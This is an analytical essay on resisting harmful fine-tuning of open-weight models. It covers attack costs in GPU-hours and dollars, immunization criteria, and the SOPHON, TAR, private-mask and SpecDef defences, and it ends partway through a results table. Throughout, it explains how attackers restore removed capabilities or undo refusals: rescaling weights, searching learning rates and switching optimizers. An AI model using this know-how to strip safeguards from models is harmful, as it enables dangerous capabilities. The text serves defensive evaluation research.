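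An attacker with k candidate settings can advance them all together, one step each in turn, until one reaches the target. This takes at most k times the hitting time of the best candidate. In the one-weight model, trying learning rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0 this way takes at most three steps, whereas an attacker who used only 0.01 would need 230. Sensitivity to settings, which some defences rely on, therefore multiplies the number of steps by at most the number of settings worth trying, which may be ten or a hundred. As long as a good setting is among the candidates, this multiplier does not grow with how badly the others perform.

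Changes an attacker makes to the weights before training should be counted separately. Rosati and colleagues count steps only after such preparation, and say that a certificate in compute has to state the compute used for preparation separately. In one of their experiments, they trained a very small language model to lose one ability and keep others, then measured how long fine-tuning took to bring the ability back. It took 280 steps, but only 25 after they rescaled some weights in a way that left every output the same, with the same training examples and range of learning rates. They ran this comparison only once, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but the rescaling needs no training or data and almost no compute. A robust lower limit has to hold for the fastest-training version of the model that an attacker can reach with little compute, and the version the developer published may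 be much slower to train.

Expertise is the hardest cost to estimate. GPU-hours don't include the days a person spends reading papers, fixing code and recognising that a defence is present at all. Those days could easily cost more than the compute. This labour is a one-time expense if attackers share the unlocked model. If unlocking it takes $10,000 of skilled labour and a thousand people use the result, the labour cost is $10 per user.

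### The price of 10,000 steps

The *Deep Ignorance* budget is a good one to convert, because O'Brien and colleagues report enough detail to check the result. By the formula above, 300 million tokens on a 6.9-billion-parameter model take

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

Nvidia's H100, the chip they used for pretraining, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second at the relevant precision, but they measured 558 trillion in practice. At the measured speed, the attack takes about 6.2 GPU-hours. It takes 8.6 GPU-hours with their measured 8.32 operations in place of six.

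Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives the on-demand rates of Nebius, which rents out GPUs. From 1 October 2026, Nebius charges $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $5.40 for an H200, a version with more memory.

| Quantity | GPU-hours | Cost at Nebius rates |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, at 6 operations per weight and token (H100) | 6.2 | $28 |
| Attack, at 8.32 operations per weight and token (H100) | 8.6 | $39 |
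| Attack, as O'Brien and colleagues timed it (H200) | 34 | $184 |
| Pretraining one of the models (H100) | 15,632 | about $70,000 |

The timed figure is based on the reported run time for the attacks, about 17 hours on two H200s. It is four to five times the calculated figure, probably because a small fine-tuning job uses the chips less efficiently than a carefully tuned pretraining run. By either figure, the barrier this experiment demonstrated against this kind of attack is somewhere between tens of dollars and the low hundreds. A search over 20 settings at full length would raise it to about $3,700.

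The comparison with pretraining also depends on the unit. Pretraining took 1,800 times as many operations as the attack, the same ratio as in tokens. It took only 460 times as many GPU-hours and cost about 380 times as much, because the attack ran less efficiently and on more expensive chips. The $476,000 that O'Brien and colleagues paid for computing covered all their pretraining runs, not just one model.

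At $184 per 10,000 steps, fine-tuning would have to run for about 3.8 million steps to reach the cost ceiling, the price of pretraining a replacement at today's rates. No experiment on a defence for open weights has come near that length. Defences could therefore improve a great deal before the ceiling matters, and an attacker could keep fine-tuning long after an evaluation has stopped.

The same number of steps costs more on a larger model, because operations grow in proportion to the parameters that process each token. Training on 300 million tokens would cost roughly $18,000 for a model with a hundred times as many active parameters. A result reported only as "10,000 steps" would not show this difference.

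Money is an unstable unit for a different reason, which is that GPU rental prices change quickly. Citing data from the firm Ornn, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rental prices have risen 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100 since January 2026. If Nebius's rate had followed the H200 index, the $184 attack would have cost about $71 in January. Other measurements put the current price lower. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites figures from the data company Silicon Data that show the H100 rising from just under $2 an hour in January to almost $3 in August. A guarantee is most portable when stated in operations, because they don't depend on the chip or the month and anyone can convert them to money at current prices.

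### Whether data is the harder part

A defender can accept these calculations and still object that they measure the wrong thing. Extra steps take little compute, but the attacker also needs useful training data, and Casper and colleagues leave open how much of an obstacle that is.

For undoing refusals the objection has little force, since Qi and colleagues needed only a handful of examples. It is much stronger where the developer has kept the knowledge out of the model. For example, if the capability is reciting a random 20-digit number that appears nowhere in the model's training, no optimizer, rescaling or amount of hardware will produce it, except by a guess with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being right. The attacker has to obtain data that contains the number. A lower limit of this kind does not depend on how training proceeds, so it still holds under the tricks that broke the certificate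 for the one-weight model.

Dangerous knowledge is only partly like a random number, because facts in biology or chemistry are related, and a model that has lost some of them may work them out from the rest. Casper and colleagues describe research in which language models drew surprisingly general conclusions from scattered pieces of information in their training data, and note that no practical theory yet predicts when this happens. A proof that the attacker needs a certain amount of data would have to rule out this kind of inference.

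The limited evidence is consistent with the idea that data can be the attacker's main constraint in some domains. Casper and colleagues report that, in studies of filtered pretraining data, safeguards were more durable when developers removed an entire field of science or engineering. Filtering that targeted toxic language, compliance with harmful requests or narrow scientific topics did not produce durable safeguards. An attacker needs a large and varied collection of text to restore a whole field, but only a handful of examples to restore a habit. The pattern could have other causes, however, since the studies differ in models, filters and attacks.

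The experiments probably understate the cost of data. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with papers that the makers of a benchmark had already selected and labelled. A real attacker would have to find the material, judge which of it was correct and notice what was missing. At $100 an hour for someone able to do that, two hours of work would cost more than all the computing, which came to $184. Some practical skills may never have been written down, in which case fine-tuning on text would not supply them.

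An attacker who has collected the right text may not need to train on it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about the removed subject when the prompt included the relevant passage. They also observe that a person who can search for the passage could read it without the model, which limits how much the model adds. The argument over data therefore depends on how much a trained model can do with the material that a person with a search engine cannot, which multiple-choice tests of knowledge do not measure.

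Scarce data also differs from a high step count as a barrier in who can lower it. The developer can measure the released weights, but the scarcity of the data depends on what other people write, collect and share. If one group publishes a good training set, later attackers need only the compute.

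## Immunization and non-fine-tunable learning

If harmful fine-tuning is to cost an attacker more than the usual few dollars, the developer has to build that resistance into the weights before release. Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues (2022) described an early version of this approach in *Self-Destructing Models*. They observed that large pretrained models reduce the data and expertise needed for every new application, including harmful ones, and proposed training that raises those requirements again for the harmful ones. They call this *task blocking*, which means that the model does well on the tasks its developer wants but is hard to adapt to a task the developer has named in advance.

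They measured how much data and compute an attacker needs to learn the blocked task, starting from the released model and from random weights. If both need the same amount, pretraining gives the attacker no advantage on that task.

The experiment used a very small version of BERT, an older language model mostly adapted for classifying text. The wanted task was identifying a person's profession, and the blocked task was identifying gender. During training, the algorithm repeatedly simulated an attacker. It fine-tuned a copy of the model on the blocked task for 16 steps, measured how well the copy did, and changed the original so that the next copy would do worse. The resulting model largely failed to learn gender identification in attacks of up to 1,000 steps, but it could still classify professions. Two later methods, SOPHON for image models and TAR for language models, use the same kind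 of loop.

### Four conditions for an immunized model

A model may resist retraining and still be useless, so a defence needs more than one test. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, by Rosati and colleagues, sets out four. Below, M is the original model, M* is the immunized model, and M*[t] is the immunized model after t steps of harmful fine-tuning. f measures harmfulness, and g measures general ability.

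**Resistance.** The defender picks a threshold φ, the highest harmfulness score they will accept. Strong resistance means that no amount of training takes the model past it:

f(M*[t], D_harmful) ≤ φ for all t

Weak resistance allows the attacker to succeed eventually, as long as success takes more steps than the attacker can afford. The printed formula is max_t f(M*[t], D_harmful) ≤ φ. Taken literally, it requires the highest score over all steps to stay below the threshold, which is the strong condition again. The surrounding text makes the intention clear, and the hitting time expresses it without the ambiguity:

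τ_φ(M*; A) = the smallest t for which f(M*[t], D_harmful) > φ

Weak resistance with budget B then means τ_φ(M*; A) > B for every attack A in the family, and strong resistance means τ_φ is infinite. A claim in this form must include B and the attack family, both of which the original formula omits.

The result also depends on the threshold φ. Rosati and colleagues recommend setting it at the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. A looser option is to require only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. They do not consider this a real defence, but they think it is a reasonable first goal on difficult datasets.

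**Stability.** Before any attack, the immunized model should be about as capable as the original on a reference dataset:

g(M*[0], D_ref) ≈ g(M[0], D_ref)

They would measure this on standard capability benchmarks, and add that immunization must not make the model easier to manipulate through its prompts. The formula does not specify how much loss "≈" permits.

**Generalization.** The defender will rarely have the attacker's data, so a defence built with one set of harmful examples should also resist an attack that uses a different set. The two sets may come from the same domain, such as two samples of toxic text, or from different domains, such as toxic text and answers to criminal questions.

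**Trainability.** On a harmless dataset, the immunized model should learn about as well as the original in about as many steps:

g(M*[t₁], D_ok) ≈ g(M[t₂], D_ok), with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

Testing whether an immunized model can still learn harmless tasks only works on tasks that it does badly at first, since otherwise it has nothing to learn. Rosati and colleagues make this ability optional, because a model that nobody can retrain still stops attackers. But they expect that people with harmless purposes would then try to undo the defence, and an attacker could use whatever those people published.

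### Where the conditions give odd answers

Rosati and colleagues illustrate their framework with a deliberately simple defence of Llama-2-7b-chat. The defence trains the model to refuse harmful questions from BeaverTails while raising its loss on the harmful answers. After a 75-step attack, the defended model's average harmfulness was 1.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as the original model's before any attack. But by then the defended model was no longer writing sentences. After 25 steps it gave no answer to a sample question, and after 50 it produced strings of disconnected common words.

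Since gibberish is harmless, the model satisfies the resistance condition for as long as it stays broken. It also meets the stability condition, which compares the two models before the attack, because its loss on ordinary text had barely changed. It fails the trainability condition because it could not learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video games into structured records. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the experiment shows neither strong nor weak resistance, because it was too short and the only higher learning rate they tried produced harmful behaviour.

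An attacker whose copy collapses still has the downloaded file, so they lose only one training run, here 75 steps, and can use other settings in the next. Collapse may do more damage to a harmless user than to an attacker, if the user's fine-tuning triggers it by accident. Rosati and colleagues prefer the word "immunization" to "self-destruction" partly for this reason. They also think some developers will want the model to keep working after someone has tried to train it for harm. Under the limit that Hossain and colleagues set on lost ability, a collapse would count as only one failed attempt.

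Suppose the developer publishes the one-weight model of the previous section, which turns x into a·x, as 0.1·b·x. The outputs are unchanged, but each training step now moves the model a hundredth as far. At a learning rate of 0.01, reaching the target takes about 23,000 steps instead of 230. Resistance has improved a hundredfold, stability is perfect, and so is generalization, since the slowdown applies to every dataset. The model fails only on trainability, because harmless users also wait 100 times longer. Both they and the attacker would soon find that multiplying the learning rate by 100 removes the slowdown. A defence may therefore meet the first three conditions without doing anything specific to harmful training.

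*An attacker with unfamiliar data.* The generalization condition assumes that the attack data, though unfamiliar, are still harmful. It therefore does not cover the attacks of Łucki and colleagues, who restored hazardous capabilities with ten examples unrelated to the hazard, or Qi and colleagues, who weakened refusals by training on ordinary instructions. Extending the condition to cover these attacks conflicts with trainability, because the defence has to let the model learn from a harmless dataset while preventing that same dataset from reviving harmful behaviour. None of the four formulas tests for this combination, but an evaluator can add the test with little extra work by measuring f as well as g after every harmless fine-tuning run.

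### Training from scratch as the yardstick

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced *non-fine-tunable learning*. The defender names a *restricted domain*, such as inferring private traits from photographs or generating fake faces, and collects data from it. The aim is to make fine-tuning the released model in that domain take at least as much work as training a model for the task from scratch, while preserving performance on the original task.

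This replaces the threshold φ and the budget B with a comparison against training from scratch, one of the routes that set the cost ceiling. Deng and colleagues count the attack as a partial success if fine-tuning the protected model works better than training from scratch but worse than fine-tuning the original.

Comparing an attack with training from scratch is a demanding test only if the task is hard to learn from scratch. In the image experiments, "from scratch" means training a randomly initialized network on the attacker's own share of a small public dataset, and the network reaches most of its final performance within a few passes over the data. Having to do that much training would not deter an attacker who wanted a language model's general abilities, because learning those from scratch would require all of pretraining.

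### How SOPHON trains against simulated attacks

Deng and colleagues start from a trained model with weights θ and look for new weights that minimise

−E[loss on the restricted domain after fine-tuning] + μ × E[loss on the original domain]

The minus sign rewards a high loss for the attacker, and μ sets how much weight the developer gives the original task. No formula gives the loss after fine-tuning, so the algorithm has to run the fine-tuning to measure it. Each round goes as follows.

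1. The algorithm copies the current weights and draws a simulated attack at random, with its own learning rate and batch size. Some attacks start from the whole model, and others from the model with a fresh final layer.
2. It fine-tunes the copy on restricted data for 50 steps and, after each step, measures the copy's performance on other restricted data.
3. It combines the 50 measurements into one suppression loss and updates the original weights to make the simulated attacker's results worse.
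4. It takes one ordinary training step on data from the original domain, to repair any damage to the wanted task.

The default is 800 rounds, with three GPUs each simulating one attack per round, for a total of 120,000 simulated attack steps. The later tests mostly used attacks of 5,000 steps.

In step 3, the algorithm would have to differentiate through all 50 updates to know exactly how the starting weights affect the outcome. Deng and colleagues instead use a first-order approximation, which takes the gradient at the copy's final weights and applies it unchanged to the original. For the one-weight model at a learning rate of 0.01, the approximate gradient after 50 steps has the right sign but is about 1.65 times as large as the exact one. In a network with millions of weights, this error differs from one direction to another, so the update can also point the wrong way. Deng and colleagues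 acknowledge that the approximation may reduce accuracy.

The choice of suppression loss turned out to matter a great deal. The obvious choice is to take the usual classification loss, −log ŷ, where ŷ is the probability the model gives to the correct class, and push it up. Its gradient on the correct class's score has size 1 − ŷ, which grows as the model gets worse. At ŷ = 0.1 the push has strength 0.9, and at ŷ = 0.001 it is 0.999, so the process never settles. In their trials the loss jumped abruptly or overflowed. They tried two replacements for classifiers:

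- *Inverse cross-entropy*, −log(1 − ŷ), has a gradient of size ŷ on the same score. The push is 0.1 at ŷ = 0.1 and 0.001 at ŷ = 0.001, so it fades out once the model is wrong enough.
- *Divergence from uniform* pushes the model to give every class the same probability, and its gradient vanishes when it gets there.

Inverse cross-entropy needs labelled data and suppresses only the task that the labels define. A developer could use it to block racial classification of faces without affecting other uses of the same photographs. Divergence from the uniform distribution suppresses every classification task on those images and needs no labels. Deng and colleagues saw no instability in more than 200 runs with the two losses.

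A third loss is for image generators. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to a picture and generates images by removing predicted noise step by step. The suppression loss penalises the size of the prediction on restricted images, so the model learns to predict no noise there and removes none.

### What SOPHON achieved, and for how long

The main classification test used a network with 53.9 million weights that classified ImageNette, a set of ten easy image classes, with 99.6% accuracy. SOPHON lowered this to 96.2%. The restricted domain was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, where guessing scores 10%. Fine-tuning the protected model on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, or 5,000 steps, raised its accuracy only from 10.0% to 14.3%. The same training brought the unprotected model to 84.9% and a network with random initial weights to 62.7%. Final accuracy was between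 8.8% and 19.6% on four other restricted datasets, and at most 18.0% across five network designs. The defender and attacker always used separate halves of the same dataset, so these runs test generalization only within a domain.

Most of those attacks used Momentum, a simple variant of gradient descent. A separate set of runs compared optimizers, and the picture changed:

| Starting weights | Optimizer | 1 epoch | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs |
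|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Momentum | 49.3% | 60.3% | 62.2% | |
| Unprotected | Momentum | 51.5% | 83.4% | 85.0% | |
| SOPHON | Momentum | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.6% | |
| Random | Adam | 53.7% | 63.4% | 63.5% | |
| Unprotected | Adam | 87.4% | 90.1% | 89.9% | |
| SOPHON | Adam | 10.0% | 10.0% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

SOPHON had simulated Adam, and the defence held against that optimizer for ten epochs before failing. At 50 epochs, the protected model was well ahead of the best result from training from scratch. A fourth optimizer, Adadelta, reached 78.8%. Deng and colleagues put the attacker's gain over training from scratch at 10 to 13 percentage points, for about ten times the effort. By their definition, this is a partial success.

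Whether the model counts as non-fine-tunable therefore depends on the accuracy the attacker wants. Random weights are the better start for 50%, which they reach within one epoch, while the protected model needs about 20. Random weights never reach 75% on this data, but the protected model does in 50 epochs or fewer. The unprotected model needed less than one epoch, so the protection does delay the attacker, who still keeps the benefit of pretraining.

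In some runs at low learning rates, the protected model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 1%. A classifier that ignored the images would score 10%, so scoring 1% requires telling at least some classes apart and systematically choosing wrong ones. The suppression therefore seems to have left some information about the restricted domain in the weights.

For generation, the original domain was CIFAR-100 (small pictures of objects) and the restricted domain was CelebA (celebrity photographs). The measure is the mean squared error of the predicted noise, and a model that always predicts zero scores about 1. The protected model's error on faces started at 0.990 and fell to 0.705 after 20 epochs of fine-tuning, when its pictures still showed almost no recognisable face. A model with random weights reached 0.479 in the same time, and the unprotected model reached 0.457 after one epoch. The protected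 model's error rose slightly on the original domain, from 0.478 to 0.500. Its error on faces was still falling between epochs 15 and 20, from 0.750 to 0.705, and the classifier's accuracy had begun to rise at a similar point with Adam, so 20 epochs is probably too short to show how long the generator's protection lasts.

Reviewers for the security conference that accepted the paper noted that the work covers only some of the ways people adapt models, and that it is unclear how the results carry over to others.

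### Resisting every task at once

SOPHON needs a list of forbidden tasks and data for each. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) object that a developer cannot foresee how people will use a released model, so they try to make the model hard to fine-tune for any task. Their method, Private Mask Pre-Training, uses a short warm-up to find the 70% of weights with the largest gradients. Pretraining then updates only those weights and leaves the other 30% at their random starting values. The developer publishes all the weights but keeps the *mask*, a list of the trained weights, secret. Someone who fine-tunes without the mask also changes the untrained weights, and the rest of the network has never adapted to changes in them. The developer can give the mask to trusted users.

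This defence is a more serious version of the rescaled one-weight model, and it gives up trainability for everyone without permission. The experiments show a modest effect. The larger test model used the TinyLlama design, with 1.1 billion weights. Without the method, full fine-tuning raised its accuracy on SST-2, which asks whether a sentence about a film is positive, from 50.7% to 83.1%. With the method, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 76.0%, so the attacker still got more than three quarters of the gain. On QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, the attacker got a little under half. Changing the learning rate or training for more epochs did not close the gap within the ranges tested. Trusted users with the mask did at least as well as users without it, but the method only partly made up for the damage it had caused.

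Both base models scored close to chance on these two-way tasks before any fine-tuning, so the results are only weak evidence that the method preserves a model's abilities. The reported settings imply that pretraining covered about 164 million tokens, less than 1/3,000 of the number used for the models in *Deep Ignorance*. It is still unknown whether a useful model can leave 30% of its weights untrained without performing worse.

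Wang and colleagues also offer a proposition that one small step of fine-tuning without the mask raises the pretraining loss by at least a constant times the square of the learning rate. Even if true, this would not bound the steps, data or compute an attacker needs, since it covers a single step and the attacker cares about the new task's loss. The argument also has a gap. The proof sketch contains a term proportional to the learning rate, which outweighs the squared term for small steps, and they concede that its sign is not guaranteed. Suppose the untrained part is a single weight u, left at 1, and the pretraining loss is ½u². If the fine-tuning data resemble the pretraining data, a step with learning rate 0.1 moves u to 0.9 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.405. The proposition would need a further assumption to exclude such cases.

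Secrecy is the other weak point. One trusted user who leaks the mask gives it to everyone, permanently.

### TAR: simulated attacks on language models

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) extended the simulated-attacker approach to large language models. Its method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), assumes an attacker who has full access to the weights but far less compute than pretraining requires, for example enough for 500 fine-tuning steps.

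TAR has two phases. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training, which need not survive any attack by itself. Then comes a loop like SOPHON's. In each round the algorithm samples simulated attacks, runs each for 64 steps on a copy of the model, and computes a *tamper-resistance loss* at the weights where the copy ends up. It applies the resulting gradient to the original weights, again by a first-order shortcut. A second term keeps the model useful:

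λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

L_retain combines the usual prediction loss on ordinary text with a penalty for moving the model's internal activations away from their earlier values. The published model for each hazardous subject went through 750 rounds.

Like Deng and colleagues, Tamirisa and colleagues found that negating the attacker's loss fails, though for a different reason. The model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Tamirisa and colleagues instead maximised the entropy of the model's predictions on hazardous text, which is highest when every possible next token is equally likely. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any of the 64 steps. For refusals, they used a loss that rewards preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

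They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 attacks, which varied in optimizer, number of steps, data, learning rate and whether the attacker trained all the weights or a small add-on. Most attacks ran for 500 steps. They chose some attacks at the start and added others after those attacks broke earlier versions of TAR. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU without the subjects related to each hazard. Accuracy after attack is averaged over all attacks.

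| Subject | WMDP, no defence | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attack | WMDP, RMU after attack | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The unlearning method RMU lost nearly all its effect under these attacks, while TAR kept most of its effect. Tamirisa and colleagues claimed to have built the first safeguards for language models that are strongly robust to a wide variety of such attacks. They presented the result as proof that progress on the problem is possible, but did not claim a guarantee.

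The method lowered general ability by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which the paper reports as a trade-off. The loss is larger after correction for guessing, with the share of MMLU questions that the biosecurity model could answer falling from about 56% to about 40%. The stability condition does not define "approximately equal", but few developers would accept that loss in a flagship model.

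Refusals were much harder to protect. After five kinds of attack, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against the ordinary model. The conversational ability score fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

The average over attacks also makes the defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one that works. If unsuccessful attacks left the biosecurity score at 28.1% and successful ones restored it to 70.5%, an average of 35.2% would mean that about four of the 26 had succeeded completely. Tamirisa and colleagues say that robustness varied when the attacker trained a small add-on or used a learning rate outside the range that TAR had simulated. They showed that targeted training can fix such weaknesses and expected future work to do so easily. A later section reports what other teams found when they re-tested TAR.

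### Why a simulated attack gives no lower limit

These methods simulate attacks of 16 steps (*Self-Destructing Models*), 50 steps (SOPHON) and 64 steps (TAR), much shorter than real attacks. Longer simulations would take more compute in every round. The developer has to assume that a model that seems to resist fine-tuning after 50 steps will continue to resist it.

The two-weight model a·b·x from an earlier section shows how badly this can fail. In the run that started from 0.001 and succeeded after 83 steps, ab was still about 0.014 after 50 steps, and the loss had fallen by less than 3%, from 0.5 to 0.486. A defender who simulated only 50 steps would record a nearly complete success, but the attack would succeed 33 steps later. SOPHON's results with Adam follow a similar curve, with accuracy flat at 10% for ten epochs, then 50.2% at epoch 20 and 75.6% at epoch 50. The cause may be different,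 but the similarity is a reason to distrust results that are still flat when the experiment ends.

The other gap is that training covers only some of the possible attacks. A developer samples attacks from a list of optimizers, learning rates and datasets, and the trained model tends to resist the attacks on the list and similar ones. SOPHON resisted Momentum although its training simulated only Adam, so some resistance carries over to other attacks. But no theorem establishes how far, and TAR's resistance failed at some learning rates.

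Testing many attacks gives limited assurance, because an attacker can try several settings and use whichever works. Suppose a tester drew 26 attacks at random from the settings an attacker might use, and all of them failed. The 95% upper confidence bound on the share of settings that succeed would still be about 11%. If 11% did succeed, an attacker who tried 20 random settings would have about a 90% chance of finding one that works. TAR's actual record was weaker than this, and its testers picked the attacks by hand, which can make the sample harder or easier than a random one.

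Simulation still lets a developer reject a bad defence with little compute, since one successful attack is enough. Adam took the SOPHON model to 75.6% in about 12,500 steps, so the best ordinary optimizer needs no more than that to reach 75%. Proving a lower limit on the number of steps requires a cap on progress per step. Simulation cannot supply that cap, because SOPHON and TAR measure the loss only along the paths their simulated attackers took.

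## Spectral deformation and the price of undoing it

The curvature of a loss is how quickly its gradient changes as the weights move. Raising it can slow harmful training, but developers normally have to estimate the second derivatives of the loss to do so. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, argue that the computation this requires keeps the approach from scaling. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues avoid the estimation with SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), which raises the curvature by editing a few weight matrices directly. This takes seconds and requires no training. They also prove that an informed attacker can cancel the effect with resources that grow far more slowly than the strength of the defence.

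In the paper, posted in February 2026, Rosati and colleagues wrote that no existing method of resisting training had theoretical guarantees, and claimed that theirs could "provably and empirically slow" training in settings without an adversary. The word "provably" needs checking, because a defender needs a lower bound on the time an attack takes, and convergence theorems usually give an upper bound.

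### Steep directions and small steps

The *smoothness constant*, written L in this section (which never uses L for the loss), is the strongest curvature the loss has anywhere. If an attacker moves the weights by a distance d, the gradient changes by at most L × d. For a loss of ½·L·a² with a single weight a, the gradient is L·a, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies a by 1 − ηL. As in the earlier one-weight model, one learning rate reaches the minimum in a single step, in this case 1/L, and any rate above 2/L makes training diverge. Doubling L therefore halves the largest usable learning rate.

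That alone doesn't slow the attacker, because the gradient doubles too. Training slows down only if the loss is steep in one direction and shallow in another that the attacker needs. Suppose the loss is ½(1,000,000·a² + b²), starting from a = b = 1. Gradient descent diverges along a at any constant learning rate above 0.000002. At 0.000001, a reaches zero in one step, but b shrinks by only a millionth of its value per step and needs about 2.3 million steps to fall to a tenth.

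Rosati and colleagues chose to raise L after considering other ways to delay an attacker. Releasing weights that lie far from any harmful solution is difficult because pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks, and training methods designed to increase the distance have worked badly. Adding noise to the gradients, another option, has failed as a defence in other areas of machine learning.

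### From one weight matrix to the whole model

The *Hessian* is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, with a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights it has 64 quintillion entries, too many to write out. A *singular value* of a matrix is the factor by which it stretches inputs along one of its principal directions, and σ₁ is the largest. The Hessian's σ₁ is the size of the strongest curvature at the current weights, and L is at least as large.

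Rosati and colleagues bound this value from below using a single weight matrix. They start from the fact that part of a table never stretches more than the whole table, so any block of the Hessian gives a lower bound. The block for the first and third layers of a three-layer network is a product of three matrices, A, B and C. B is the weight matrix of the layer between them, while A and C depend on the training data and the network's activations. The theorem then gives

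σ₁(Hessian) ≥ σ(A) × σ₁(B) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of A and C, and the two cosines measure how closely the directions B stretches line up with those A and C pass on. In the three-weight model a·b·c·x, the second derivative of the output with respect to a and c is b·x, so a large b makes the effect of a depend strongly on c.

Suppose σ(A) and σ(C) are 0.5 and both cosines are 0.1. If B's largest singular value is 1, the Hessian's largest singular value is at least 0.0025. Raising B's to 10,000 raises this lower bound to 25. But if either cosine is zero, the bound is zero no matter how large B's largest singular value is. Rosati and colleagues advise choosing more layers or more singular values when the directions are poorly aligned.

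The theorem also has a gap that matters for a defence, because a singular value gives the size of the curvature but not its sign. Large steps overshoot when the curvature is strongly positive, but strong negative curvature would help the attacker, because the loss falls faster the further training moves the weights.

### Changing the weights but not the outputs

SpecDef picks a few layers, multiplies the largest singular values of their weight matrices by a factor α, and adds a compensating layer that divides the same directions by α. The outputs stay the same except for rounding. In their experiments, Rosati and colleagues mostly deformed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model with 20 billion parameters, takes less than 15 seconds.

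A one-weight model shows how this disrupts training. Suppose the model returns 1·x, and the developer rewrites it as c·b·x with b = α = 10,000 and c = 1/α = 0.0001. Adam's first step changes every weight by about the learning rate, regardless of the size of its gradient. At a learning rate of 0.00001, that step changes c, and therefore the output, by about a tenth. At a learning rate of 0.0001, it can double the output or reduce it to zero.

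Rosati and colleagues use this to choose α. They observe that many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about one millionth, so an α of a million or more should leave no rate that is both safe and useful. They find this minimum rate by experiment, and it depends partly on the attacker's number format. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounding erases any change to a weight of 0.01 that is smaller than about 0.00003, whereas a 32-bit format keeps changes tens of thousands of times smaller. An attacker willing to use more memory could therefore train below the usual minimum, and SpecDef would then at most slow the attack.

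The deformation barely affects ordinary use. At α = 1,000, 100,000 and one billion, the model's scores on MMLU and three other general benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point, and sometimes rose. But the deformation hinders harmless training as much as harmful training. Rosati and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it means the method fails trainability, one of the four conditions for immunization described earlier.

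### What "provably slows" covers

Rosati and colleagues take their step counts from standard convergence theory. For gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/L, the count is

(L × d / ε)²

where d is the distance from the starting weights to a solution and ε is the size to which the gradient has to fall. Nesterov's accelerated method, which adds momentum, needs √(2Ld²/ε) − 1 steps to bring the loss within ε of its minimum. Both counts grow with L, and the paper prints them with a "≥" sign and calls them lower bounds.

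The proofs in the appendix give step counts that are sufficient for one method to reach error ε. They start from an upper bound on the method's error after k steps and solve for the k at which that bound equals ε. The method may reach that error much earlier, so a defender cannot use these counts as a minimum.

Take the loss ½·L·a², with L at one million, a starting distance of 1 and a target gradient of 0.1. The formula for gradient descent gives 10¹⁴ steps, but gradient descent at the learning rate the formula assumes takes one step.

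The 2.3 million steps in the two-weight example apply only to a constant learning rate. An attacker who can vary the rate needs only two steps: one at 0.000001, which brings a to zero, and one at 1, which brings b to zero without disturbing a. A language model's loss is far less regular, so the same trick would not carry over directly, but a bound for constant learning rates does not cover attackers who vary them.

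Rosati and colleagues also cite the classical result that no method using only gradients can beat Nesterov's rate. That result concerns the hardest losses in a broad class, and nothing shows that a deformed language model's loss is one of them.

SpecDef can provably leave the outputs unchanged while pushing the released model's largest curvature above a chosen value, provided the directions line up. If the loss curves upward in the direction of largest curvature, this limits the constant learning rate that plain gradient descent can use near the released weights. This limit does not set a minimum number of steps, so SpecDef has no certificate in the sense of the earlier sections, not even an attack-relative one. The experiments also use AdamW, which the step counts do not cover.

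Any guarantee for SpecDef would also have to specify which weights the attacker trains. In their later paper on information content, Rosati and colleagues point out that a function-preserving change confined to frozen weights leaves the exact gradients of all other weights unchanged.

### Experiments in which training breaks down

The main tests used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. In one, the attack was meant to restore hazardous biology knowledge that an unlearning method called ELM had removed. In the other, the ordinary model was trained to give harmful answers from BeaverTails. Rosati and colleagues tried five learning rates spanning a factor of 30, with three runs at each.

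They ended a run when the model scored above 60% on the attacker's task or when training diverged, which they defined as a doubling of perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so doubling it adds about 0.69 to the loss. Following *Self-Destructing Models*, they counted a collapsed model as a success for the defence. For GPT-OSS-20B they used LoRA and three learning rates.

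| Model and attack | Undefended: steps to pass 60% | Final score, α = 1,000 | Final score, α = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, relearning biology | 26 to 120 | 22% to 42% | 19% to 22% |
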